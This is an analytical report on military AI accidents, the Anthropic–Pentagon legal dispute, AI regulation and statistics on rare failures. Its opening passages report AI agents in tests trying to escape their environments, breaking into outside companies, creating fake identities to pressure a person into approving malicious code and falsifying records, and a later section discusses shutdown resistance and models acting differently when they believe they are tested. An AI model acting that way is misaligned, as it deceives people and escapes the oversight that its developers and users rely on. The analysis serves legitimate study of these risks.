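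The misaligned reading involves a training decision that would also interest an accident investigator. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without those exercises more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more such training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Ding's lifecycle theory predicts early decisions of this sort, although this one was about what to reward rather than what to display.

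Different models behaved differently when Anthropic simulated the same faulty exercise, so the configuration was not the whole explanation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 31 percent and Sonnet 5 in 12 percent. The trouble also extended beyond hacking exercises, where attacking is the job. In simulated software and data work that had nothing to do with hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundaries of its environment in about 60 percent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did.

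These results favour the misaligned reading, at least for Mythos 5. But a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct when researchers have built one, so the percentages cannot show how often it would do the same harm to real people.

Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the agents in its tests internet access. One agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026). An accidental connection cannot explain that behaviour, though the institute had also switched off some safeguards. The OpenAI case went further, because its agents coordinated their work and some falsified records, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of an outside inquiry. Similar behaviour by Claude would have been much stronger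 evidence of an early step towards loss of control.

METR, the research organisation that carried out that inquiry, has also agreed to investigate the Claude incidents and will have access to Anthropic's staff and records. Google could add evidence by replaying its three cases to measure how often Gemini stops after seeing that a company is real. If it nearly always stops, the open connection would explain most of what happened, but if it usually carries on, the three stops in May were lucky.

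## How contracts, laws and treaties separate the two risks

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the family of models behind four of those break-ins, since 2024. In early 2026 its developer, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon over whether Claude could run weapons without a human decision. The two kinds of risk are hard to separate by contract, because the same model can summarise documents, attack computer networks and pick targets. Laws and treaties mostly separate them by who is using a system and for what purpose.

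### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

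Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this work dependably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This is an argument about near-term harm, and someone could have made it about Patriot's automatic mode. It would also no longer hold if the models became reliable enough.

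Anthropic objected to surveillance mostly because it believed that AI made possible kinds that existing law was not written to address, and that a promise to stay within the law would therefore not protect people. In an essay that January, Amodei had called for firm limits on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Grey and Segerie count permanent totalitarianism as an existential outcome, so the two clauses partly concerned both kinds of risk.

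The Pentagon thought a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

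Michael's worry is reasonable in principle, since a system that fails to act can also get soldiers killed, as Patriot did at Dhahran. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor which reserves control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty". But the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. If Claude refused an order, it would be because of its training, so deleting the clauses would not prevent the refusal.

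### Two labels and two rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to end all business with it. He then formally applied the label under two laws.

On 27 August Lin struck down the first label. The label rested on section 3252, a law covering the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read the law as aimed at secret acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models already in military use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that a day after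 the formal decision, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

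On 25 September 2026, two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* upheld the second label under a 2018 supply chain law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case in Lin's order involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found no sign of malice, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

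Anthropic replied that it could not alter a model once the military had it. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need newer versions, and that Anthropic would shape each one through training.

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate orders under separate laws, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review orders under the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin thought it was retaliating against a critic, while the appeals court thought it was responding to the refusal of a contract term. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the wider bans remain blocked.

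Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought the 2018 law was about deception, and warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused a demand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other kinds of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the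 full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The government may also appeal against Lin's ruling.

Anthropic argued that Claude should be kept away from autonomous weapons because nobody can fully predict what a large language model will do. The government used the same unpredictability to justify keeping Anthropic away from the Pentagon. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers told Lin that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" to assess like hardware. At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

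Every supplier's models are unpredictable, though, and the Pentagon labelled only one supplier. So the label mainly reflects a dispute about who decides how the military uses AI. The appeals court largely treated it that way. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that balancing the competing risks is a job for the president and the defense secretary.

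Anthropic's restrictions covered autonomous killing but apparently not decision support, so they would not have prevented the use of Claude alongside Maven in the war in which American missiles hit the Minab school.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to the preamble, this is because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and because international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. These reasons concern legal authority and do not imply that military AI is safer.

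The rule for systems that pass from one user to another confirms this. If a police force starts using software built for an army, the Act applies to that software from then on, even if nobody has altered the code. A system on sale for both military and civilian purposes is also covered, although its military use remains excluded.

The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large accidents, help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that escape human control. An army that buys such a model in Europe benefits from this work. However, the Act does not require anyone to repeat the assessment for a battlefield, where the model might have different tools and an enemy might try to fool it.

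### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law uses this phrase for much smaller disasters than Grey and Segerie do. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

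- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item is close to loss of control, while a single missile strike could reach the threshold of 50 casualties. SB 53 therefore puts a possible early stage of an existential catastrophe in the same category as harm on the scale of an ordinary military accident.

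It then excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Without that exclusion, an autonomous weapon running on a frontier model might fall under the second item, since it would kill people without human oversight. The exclusion reflects California's limited authority, because a state generally cannot regulate federal operations. It is narrower than the European exclusion because it does not mention foreign armed forces or cover unlawful federal attacks. The law would still not cover a case like Minab, even if the strike was a war crime, because a person apparently approved it and no model escaped anyone's control.

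### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no legal force, but governments commissioned it as a shared evidence base. It covers general-purpose AI and focuses on new risks from the most capable models. It has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems and loss of control, but none on military targeting.

This boundary is mainly about technology and expertise. A drone program that can recognise only propane tanks raises few of the questions that the report's contributors study. But a general-purpose model is the same technology when an intelligence analyst uses it, and the evidence on unreliability still applies. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 is explicitly limited to non-military uses. A government that wants an international assessment of how language models fail in military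 work therefore cannot get one from the report or the panel.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves them to work out what is appropriate for each weapon. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

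The directive's more specific requirements resemble lessons from past accidents. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions. Designers must reduce both the chance of an unintended attack and its consequences, the two quantities Scharre uses to measure danger. The department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to switch off an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. Researchers who worry about loss of control want much the same ability, but they also worry that a system might resist being switched off.

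Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the need is urgent. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against fast attacks are exempt, which probably includes Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. So the kind of weapon that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably not need this review. The exemption exists because people cannot approve every shot against a large salvo of missiles, and it does not show that the weapons are low-risk.

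The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, and it barely affects software that only recommends targets, since that software is not a weapon. These limits depend on a system's function, and unlike the European and Californian exclusions, they come from a department that could remove them. Hegseth could also weaken the directive without a vote in Congress. Anthropic's clause would have been harder for him to change alone, because both parties must agree to change a contract.

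### The Geneva conference

A Pentagon directive binds only the Pentagon. Many governments want a treaty, and in November 2026 they tried to start negotiating one at a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary standards.

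*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a one-year deadline. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the draft proposed negotiating only an "instrument" of unspecified legal status, though it still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. both were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

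A group of government experts will work on this text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a set of voluntary standards. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Løvold is right that the United States and Russia can each block a binding text. The experts' work might still be useful, because willing states could take a draft to another forum, as they did with the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and a similar one would not bind Russia, whose army apparently sent a self-targeting drone to Zaporizhzhia.

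The argument in Geneva was mainly about whether states would accept new legal obligations. Some campaigners work on both kinds of risk. Max Tegmark, Hawking's co-author in 2014, called the Geneva result an "empty agreement", and his Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the risk of human extinction.

### What falls between the rules

Each rule leaves something out for different reasons, but some systems fall outside all of them. The table applies three of the rules to four kinds of failure, assuming that the military systems are American and that their use is otherwise lawful.

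| Failure | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software recommends a school and an officer approves it | Excluded as military | Not one of the three listed acts | Little bearing, as the software is not a weapon |
| An autonomous drone attacks the wrong building | Excluded as military | Excluded as federal activity | Covered |
| A commercial model breaks into outside companies during its developer's tests | Provider must assess and reduce serious risks | Covered only if the possible harm is large enough | Not a Pentagon weapon |
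| The military uses the same model for hacking and it attacks the wrong network | Military use excluded | Excluded as federal activity | Excluded as a cyber capability |

The last row is the most worrying, because it combines the recklessness seen in the company's tests with a use that Anthropic's military terms allowed. The Geneva text probably won't cover such a case either, since governments there are discussing weapons that apply physical force. The laws of war still apply to cyberattacks, and the Pentagon may have classified rules on AI hacking, but the public can't tell whether those rules deal with a model that goes beyond its assigned target.

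### The case for separate rules

Secrecy is one good reason not to put all of this under one law. SB 53 relies partly on publication, and a public account of how an air-defence system fails would help anyone planning to attack it. A state emergency office or a product regulator in Brussels also has no general right to see classified information.

The laws of war also apply a different test from product safety law, because a missile that kills an enemy soldier, unlike a car that kills someone, may have worked as intended and been used lawfully. Military lawyers have to judge whether an attack distinguished soldiers from civilians, and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage.

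The two risks also require different expertise. Someone who can tell whether a language model is hiding its reasoning may know nothing about radar or rules of engagement, and few weapons testers know how training could lead a model to take dangerous risks. A single regulator would need both kinds of specialist and might assess neither risk well.

These are strong arguments for leaving decisions about the use of force to military institutions and the laws of war, but weaker arguments for keeping technical evidence about the two risks separate. An army needs to know if a general-purpose model tends to ignore signs that it has the wrong target, whichever law governs the army. Secrecy can also keep the lessons of an accident from people who could use them, as it has with the unpublished Minab inquiry.

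Developers could be required to tell military customers about dangerous behaviour they find in civilian tests, and armed forces could report failures to developers through people with security clearance. This would not change any regulator's authority. It would work only if the Pentagon trusted its suppliers with some details of its failures, which is hard to imagine with Anthropic while the two are in court.

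## What accident records can and cannot predict about autonomous weapons

Even if armies and AI developers exchanged their accident reports, a defence ministry choosing an autonomous weapon would still want to know how often it would attack the wrong target. The cases from 1979 to 2026 are a good guide to what the ministry should check before buying, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of that rate.

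### The cases side by side

In this table, "known beforehand" means that somebody had noticed the fault, or clear signs of it, before it did any harm.

| Case | Fault | Human part | Time to react | What limited the harm | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data in the live warning system | Staff ran tests on connected computers | Minutes | Checks with the sensor sites | Unclear |
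| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip | Designers left outgoing messages unchecked | Minutes | Mismatched screens; checks with the sensor sites | No sign of it |
| Oko satellites, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds resembled missile exhaust | Petrov reported a false alarm | Minutes | Petrov's judgement, then ground radar | No sign of it |
| Vincennes, 1988 | No display of whether an aircraft was climbing | Crew reported a descent; captain fired | Under 4 minutes | Nothing | Yes, an engineer had objected |
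| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Clock error | Army sent a vague warning | Two weeks to act on the fault | Nothing | Yes |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Criteria too broad; no IFF reply | Crew trusted the screen and fired | About 1 minute | Nothing | Yes, from tests |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | False missile tracks | Officer readied launchers while batteries were in automatic mode | Not public | A firing ban, afterwards | Yes, the false tracks |
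| Minab school, 2026 | Outdated record | Nobody updated the database; a person apparently approved the strike | Years to correct the record | Nothing | Yes, analysts had seen the changes |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot apparently misidentified the cargo | Analyst turned the answer into a formal report | Not public | Officials checked the original intelligence | Not public |
| Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026 | Drone failed to get round a building | Operators apparently aimed it at a petrol station | None after launch | One warhead | Not public |
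| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Open connection; models discounted evidence | Testers misconfigured the network | 10 to 34 hours per run | Time limits, budgets, an outside scanner | Not the connection |

People died in six of these cases, and in five of them someone already knew about the fault or had seen signs of it. That fits Ding's lifecycle theory, but it may partly reflect how inquiries work. After a death, investigators search years of test reports for a missed warning, which they have less reason to do after a six-minute false alarm.

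More time helped only when someone was checking. Officers at NORAD had several minutes and a second source of information, which let them identify the false alarms. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute and no second source. But the Minab record had been wrong for about a decade, and a Claude run could go on all day without anyone noticing.

Checks against independent information ended most of the harmless alarms. The Petrov case was a partial exception, because he reported a false alarm before radar could confirm that it was one. The table includes only nuclear false alarms that did not start a war, so it cannot show how often such checks would fail.

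### Patriot's error rate

The 2003 Patriot cases come closest to giving a rate. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. With so few engagements, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 57 percent. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), a study of how well the Army fitted the system to its users, leaves out the F-16 incident and counts two in 11, or 18 percent.

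Both percentages depend heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires, and they can change while the danger to friendly pilots stays the same. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had engaged them all, the same three incidents would have made up 3 percent of engagements. If Iraq had fired none, they would have made up 100 percent.

A pilot would care more about the risk per flight. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 flights by the United States and its allies, which gives a very different picture:

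| Count | Out of | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 12 engagements | 25% | 5% to 57% |
| 2 shootdowns | 11 engagements | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| 3 incidents | 41,000 flights | 1 in 13,700 | 1 in 66,000 to 1 in 4,700 |
| 2 shootdowns | 41,000 flights | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 169,000 to 1 in 5,700 |

The board also pointed out that about 60 Patriot batteries were watching these flights, so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every battery had seen every flight, there would have been 2.46 million observations and one shootdown for every 1.2 million. Even a very low error rate can therefore kill people when batteries observe friendly aircraft so often.

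The figure per flight also understates the risk. The 41,000 flights cover 30 days, but the Air Force stopped Patriots from firing without permission about two weeks into the war, after the F/A-18 was lost on 2 April. If the flights were spread evenly, only about 19,000 took place before then, which doubles the rate to about 1 in 9,600.

All these intervals assume that each engagement or flight carried the same risk, independently of the others. But the batteries shared a design and some faults, and commanders changed the rules after the first shootdown. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows, even for another war with the same weapon.

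### What can be learned from zero accidents

Some accidents have never happened, and zero divided by any number of trials is zero. That does not make the risk zero. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains a simple way to put an upper limit on it, called the rule of three. If the chance of an accident in one trial is p, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

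(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is larger than about 30.

Eypasch was writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed their keyhole operations had no serious complications. None of the published series he looked at reported a damaged blood vessel that led to a patient losing a limb or dying. But some series were so small that the true rate of such injuries could have been as high as 12 in 100.

The same rule applies to nuclear war by accident. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, so two nuclear-armed rivals have gone 77 years without an accidental nuclear war. The upper limit is 3/77, or about 3.9 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in the next 50 years would be 86 percent. The same 77-year record is equally compatible with a risk close to zero.

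The 77 quiet years help a little in judging the estimate by Barrett and his colleagues, whose 90 percent interval ran from about 0.02 to 7 percent a year. If the risk had been 7 percent every year, the chance of 77 quiet years would have been only 0.4 percent, so the top of that range looks too high as a long-run average. The chance would have been 46 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and 98 percent at 0.02 percent. The quiet years are therefore only about twice as likely under the lowest estimate as under the central estimate of 1 percent.

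### Why years are not trials

Years are also poor substitutes for independent trials. The risk in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was surely far higher than in a calm year. The rule of three bounds only the average risk, so 77 quiet years cannot rule out a 50 percent risk in 1962 alone. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, add that tension can cause more false alarms. Faults also persist, as when the same NORAD chip caused alarms on 3 and 6 June 1980.

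The weapons and the countries that hold them have changed too. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that the world's stockpile has fallen more than 80 percent from its peak, but that more states have nuclear weapons and new technologies have appeared. Next year's risk could therefore be higher or lower than the historical average.

A long peace alone is weak evidence that the world has become safer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated wars from 1823 to 2003 on the assumption that the underlying risk never changed. About 62 percent of the simulations contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The risk may have fallen since then, but the peace could also have occurred by chance.

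One way to estimate risk from a record with no events is to combine it with other knowledge. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend starting with an explicit estimate based on everything already known, then updating it with the data. They warn that supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting answers. For example, two common ones give average risks of about 1.3 and 0.6 percent a year after 77 years without an event.

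Near misses are the obvious extra evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including the Second World War, but did not estimate a probability from them because historians disagree about how close each came to nuclear war. A longer list of incidents would not settle those disagreements. For example, accounts differ on whether a Soviet submarine commander ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

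### How accidents get into the record

Even a basic count of accidents depends on what people report. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is secret, and its public summary states that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* says that the main AI incident databases mostly collect media reports, which probably cover a small fraction of incidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes a press article on the 2003 Patriot incidents that relies partly on a CBS report.

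Media-based records can also count events other than accidents. OECD's *French Defense Firms Expand AI-Powered Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) classifies news about a drone company's funding and expansion as an "AI Hazard" because the drones could plausibly cause harm. That may be a reasonable warning, but someone plotting these entries over time might mistake growing investment for increasing danger.

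The public is much more likely to learn of a fatal error than of one that somebody caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon makes 1,000 errors and ten of them are fatal. If the public learns of nine of the fatal errors but only 99 of the other 990, it will know of 108 errors, about 8 percent of them fatal, when the true share is 1 percent. It would greatly underestimate how often the weapon goes wrong and greatly overestimate how often an error kills.

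Researchers add a further bias when they choose famous failures to study. These cases can show how accidents happen, but not how often the same conditions occur without an accident. Many crews have used bad displays without shooting down an airliner, but researchers rarely study those crews.

Inquiries also tend to blame the people nearest the accident. Ding points out that military boards of inquiry usually consist of operators who do not want to implicate senior procurement officials, so the boards rarely examine the design process. The Army's study of the 2003 shootdowns began with a general's worry about inattentive crews and became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley's team instead traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking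 whether the operators could do it.

Accident statistics can depend on who or what is blamed. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. The National Academies attribute the launch to a technical malfunction during maintenance, which was India's first explanation. Five months later, India dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. A researcher could record the launch as a machine failure or a human one, depending on which statement they read.

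### The accident nobody could record

An extinction would leave nobody to add it to the list. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history look safer than it was. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption that only one civilisation in ten would survive. About 500 planets have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 still have people. Survivors on those 550 planets would find an eruption in the past of only 9 percent of them, so the true risk is 5.5 times what they see. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it,

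true risk ÷ apparent risk = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this leaves out half the evidence. He agrees that the survivors' history will contain too few disasters. But their long survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel out. A person who tosses a coin 1,000 times and always gets tails should conclude that heads is unlikely, even if a single heads would have killed them.

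Thomas's argument seems right for someone who treats their own survival as evidence, as people normally do with risks they have lived through. The dispute makes little difference for nuclear war. If such a war had a 7 percent chance of causing extinction, roughly the ratio between the specialists' two forecasts in the 2023 tournament, the formula with P at 50 percent would give a correction factor of only 1.04.

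It could matter more for an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, but the larger problem there is the short record. Even if years counted as identical trials, three years of widely used AI agents without such a catastrophe would give an upper limit of 63 percent on its yearly probability. (This figure uses the exact formula because three years are too few for the 3/n approximation.) A forecast of that risk has to come almost entirely from arguments about how the systems work.

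### What carries over to learning systems

Some lessons about weapons, such as those about confusing displays, should carry over well because they concern armies more than any particular technology. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes software that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level for each. A commander who approves a target from that list relies on earlier choices about what to include and emphasise, much as the Vincennes crew relied on a display that did not show whether an aircraft was climbing.

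The lessons about training and procurement also seem to apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats AI's tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions as a problem for designers rather than operators, because an army can do little to improve oversight once a system is in service. Haste is at least as dangerous with new software as with old, because there is more to check. Hawley found that Patriot's operators had gradually become supervisors of automation without matching changes in their training. An army that adds AI to its existing weapons one update at a time could easily repeat this.

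Error rates carry over much less well. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists, among the ways AI weapons differ from conventional ones, that a learned model can become less accurate as the world changes. An update can also change a model's behaviour abruptly. Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 trials without an error, which gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent on its error rate, and its developer then retrains it. The trials tested the old program, so the limit may not hold for the new one. Claude Mythos 5, for example, often tried to cross the boundaries of its environment in simulated tasks, while its successor never did. The old record would have been too pessimistic about the successor, but another update could make a model's behaviour worse. Updates can cause errors in older software too, as an incomplete update did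 in the case of the Dhahran clock error.

An enemy can deliberately raise an autonomous weapon's error rate. UNIDIR lists hacking, jamming, false signals and the use of civilians as shields among the possible causes of failure in these weapons. Armies have always faced deception, but one successful trick could make many identical drones fail together. Years of safe peacetime flights would provide little evidence about that risk.

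Counting failures per trial works badly for a system that pursues goals, because one failure can lead it to try something new, as happened with Claude. A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is in a simulation. Its test results could then exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, or understate it if the model behaves well only during tests.

### Better data

The most useful addition to accident records would be a denominator for calculating accident rates. Armies could record how many hours a weapon spent in automatic mode, how many friendly or civilian objects it assessed, and how often an operator corrected it. Each entry would need to include the software version and the rules in force at the time, so that analysts did not combine results from effectively different systems.

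By the rule of three, testers would need about 61,500 independent flights without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that a new air-defence system shoots down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights, the lower of the two Patriot rates. That is far too many for a live exercise. But batteries could classify passing aircraft in peacetime with their launchers disabled, and record every case in which they would have fired. Israeli data recorders revealed Patriot's clock error in much the same way. Peacetime data would still not capture the effects of jamming, damaged equipment and frightened crews.

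Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the military to have a standard document on each AI system before awarding a contract. The document would cover the tests performed, representative training data, known ways the system fails, and suitable uses. It could have helped the Patriot crews, whose training left out a fault that testers had already found, but it would not reveal faults that nobody had looked for.

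Several proposals would improve reporting after an accident. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes the non-profit Future Society's campaign for a national AI incident database and compares the proposed database with existing American systems for aviation and medical devices. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme in May 2026 that would track AI incidents and vulnerabilities and protect people who disclosed them, though many details were vague. A US Senate bill would require the Pentagon to be notified of certain AI behaviour, including "unauthorized autonomous action".

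Protecting people who report mistakes may matter most, because operators who expect to be blamed have good reason to keep quiet about near misses. The Pentagon could keep the details secret and still publish yearly totals of errors and hours of use. Outsiders could then at least see whether errors were becoming rarer or armies were just using the weapons less.

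## The arguments for two categories, one category or a causal link

Better accident records would show how often a weapon fails, but not whether its failures are connected to the risk of human extinction. Some writers treat near-term harm and existential risk as two categories, some treat them as one, and others think near-term military AI could help cause an existential catastrophe either way. They also disagree about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI weapons are killing now.

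### Two categories

The case for keeping the risks apart goes roughly like this:

1. People can recover from a military accident and change the system that caused it, but nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe.
2. An AI system that caused such a catastrophe would resist correction, and today's weapons don't.
3. There is plenty of direct evidence about military accidents and very little about existential catastrophes.
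4. Risks that differ in these ways need different methods of study and prevention.

Conclusion: near-term harm and existential risk are separate categories and need separate work.

People who disagree about how much extinction matters can agree that it is a separate risk from the present harms of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about advanced AI, said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of present-day AI (cited in Kasirzadeh, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024). Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, think extinction by a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) is very unlikely. They also separate the risks, because a rule meant to reduce one can make the other harder to address. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might help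 prevent an AI from escaping control but make it harder to keep AI systems transparent or prevent monopolies.

The second premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever its final goal, a capable system is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains more resources. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might switch it off. The AI needs no malice to do this, but it must be able to plan how to avoid being shut down, which Patriot could not do. The Claude models in the 2026 tests worked around obstacles to their task, but there is no sign that any of them tried to stop Anthropic from ending a run.

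The first two premises also draw the boundary in different places:

| | People can recover | People can never recover |
|---|---|---|
| The machine accepts correction | A Patriot battery shoots down an allied aircraft | A false warning starts a nuclear war, and the survivors never rebuild |
| The machine resists correction | An AI agent copies itself onto other computers, but engineers eventually remove every copy | An AI system takes permanent control |

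A machine that stays under human control, as NORAD's computers did, could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe. Anyone who argues for two categories has to decide whether the outcome or the machine's behaviour separates them. If the outcome does, some ordinary military software belongs in the existential category.

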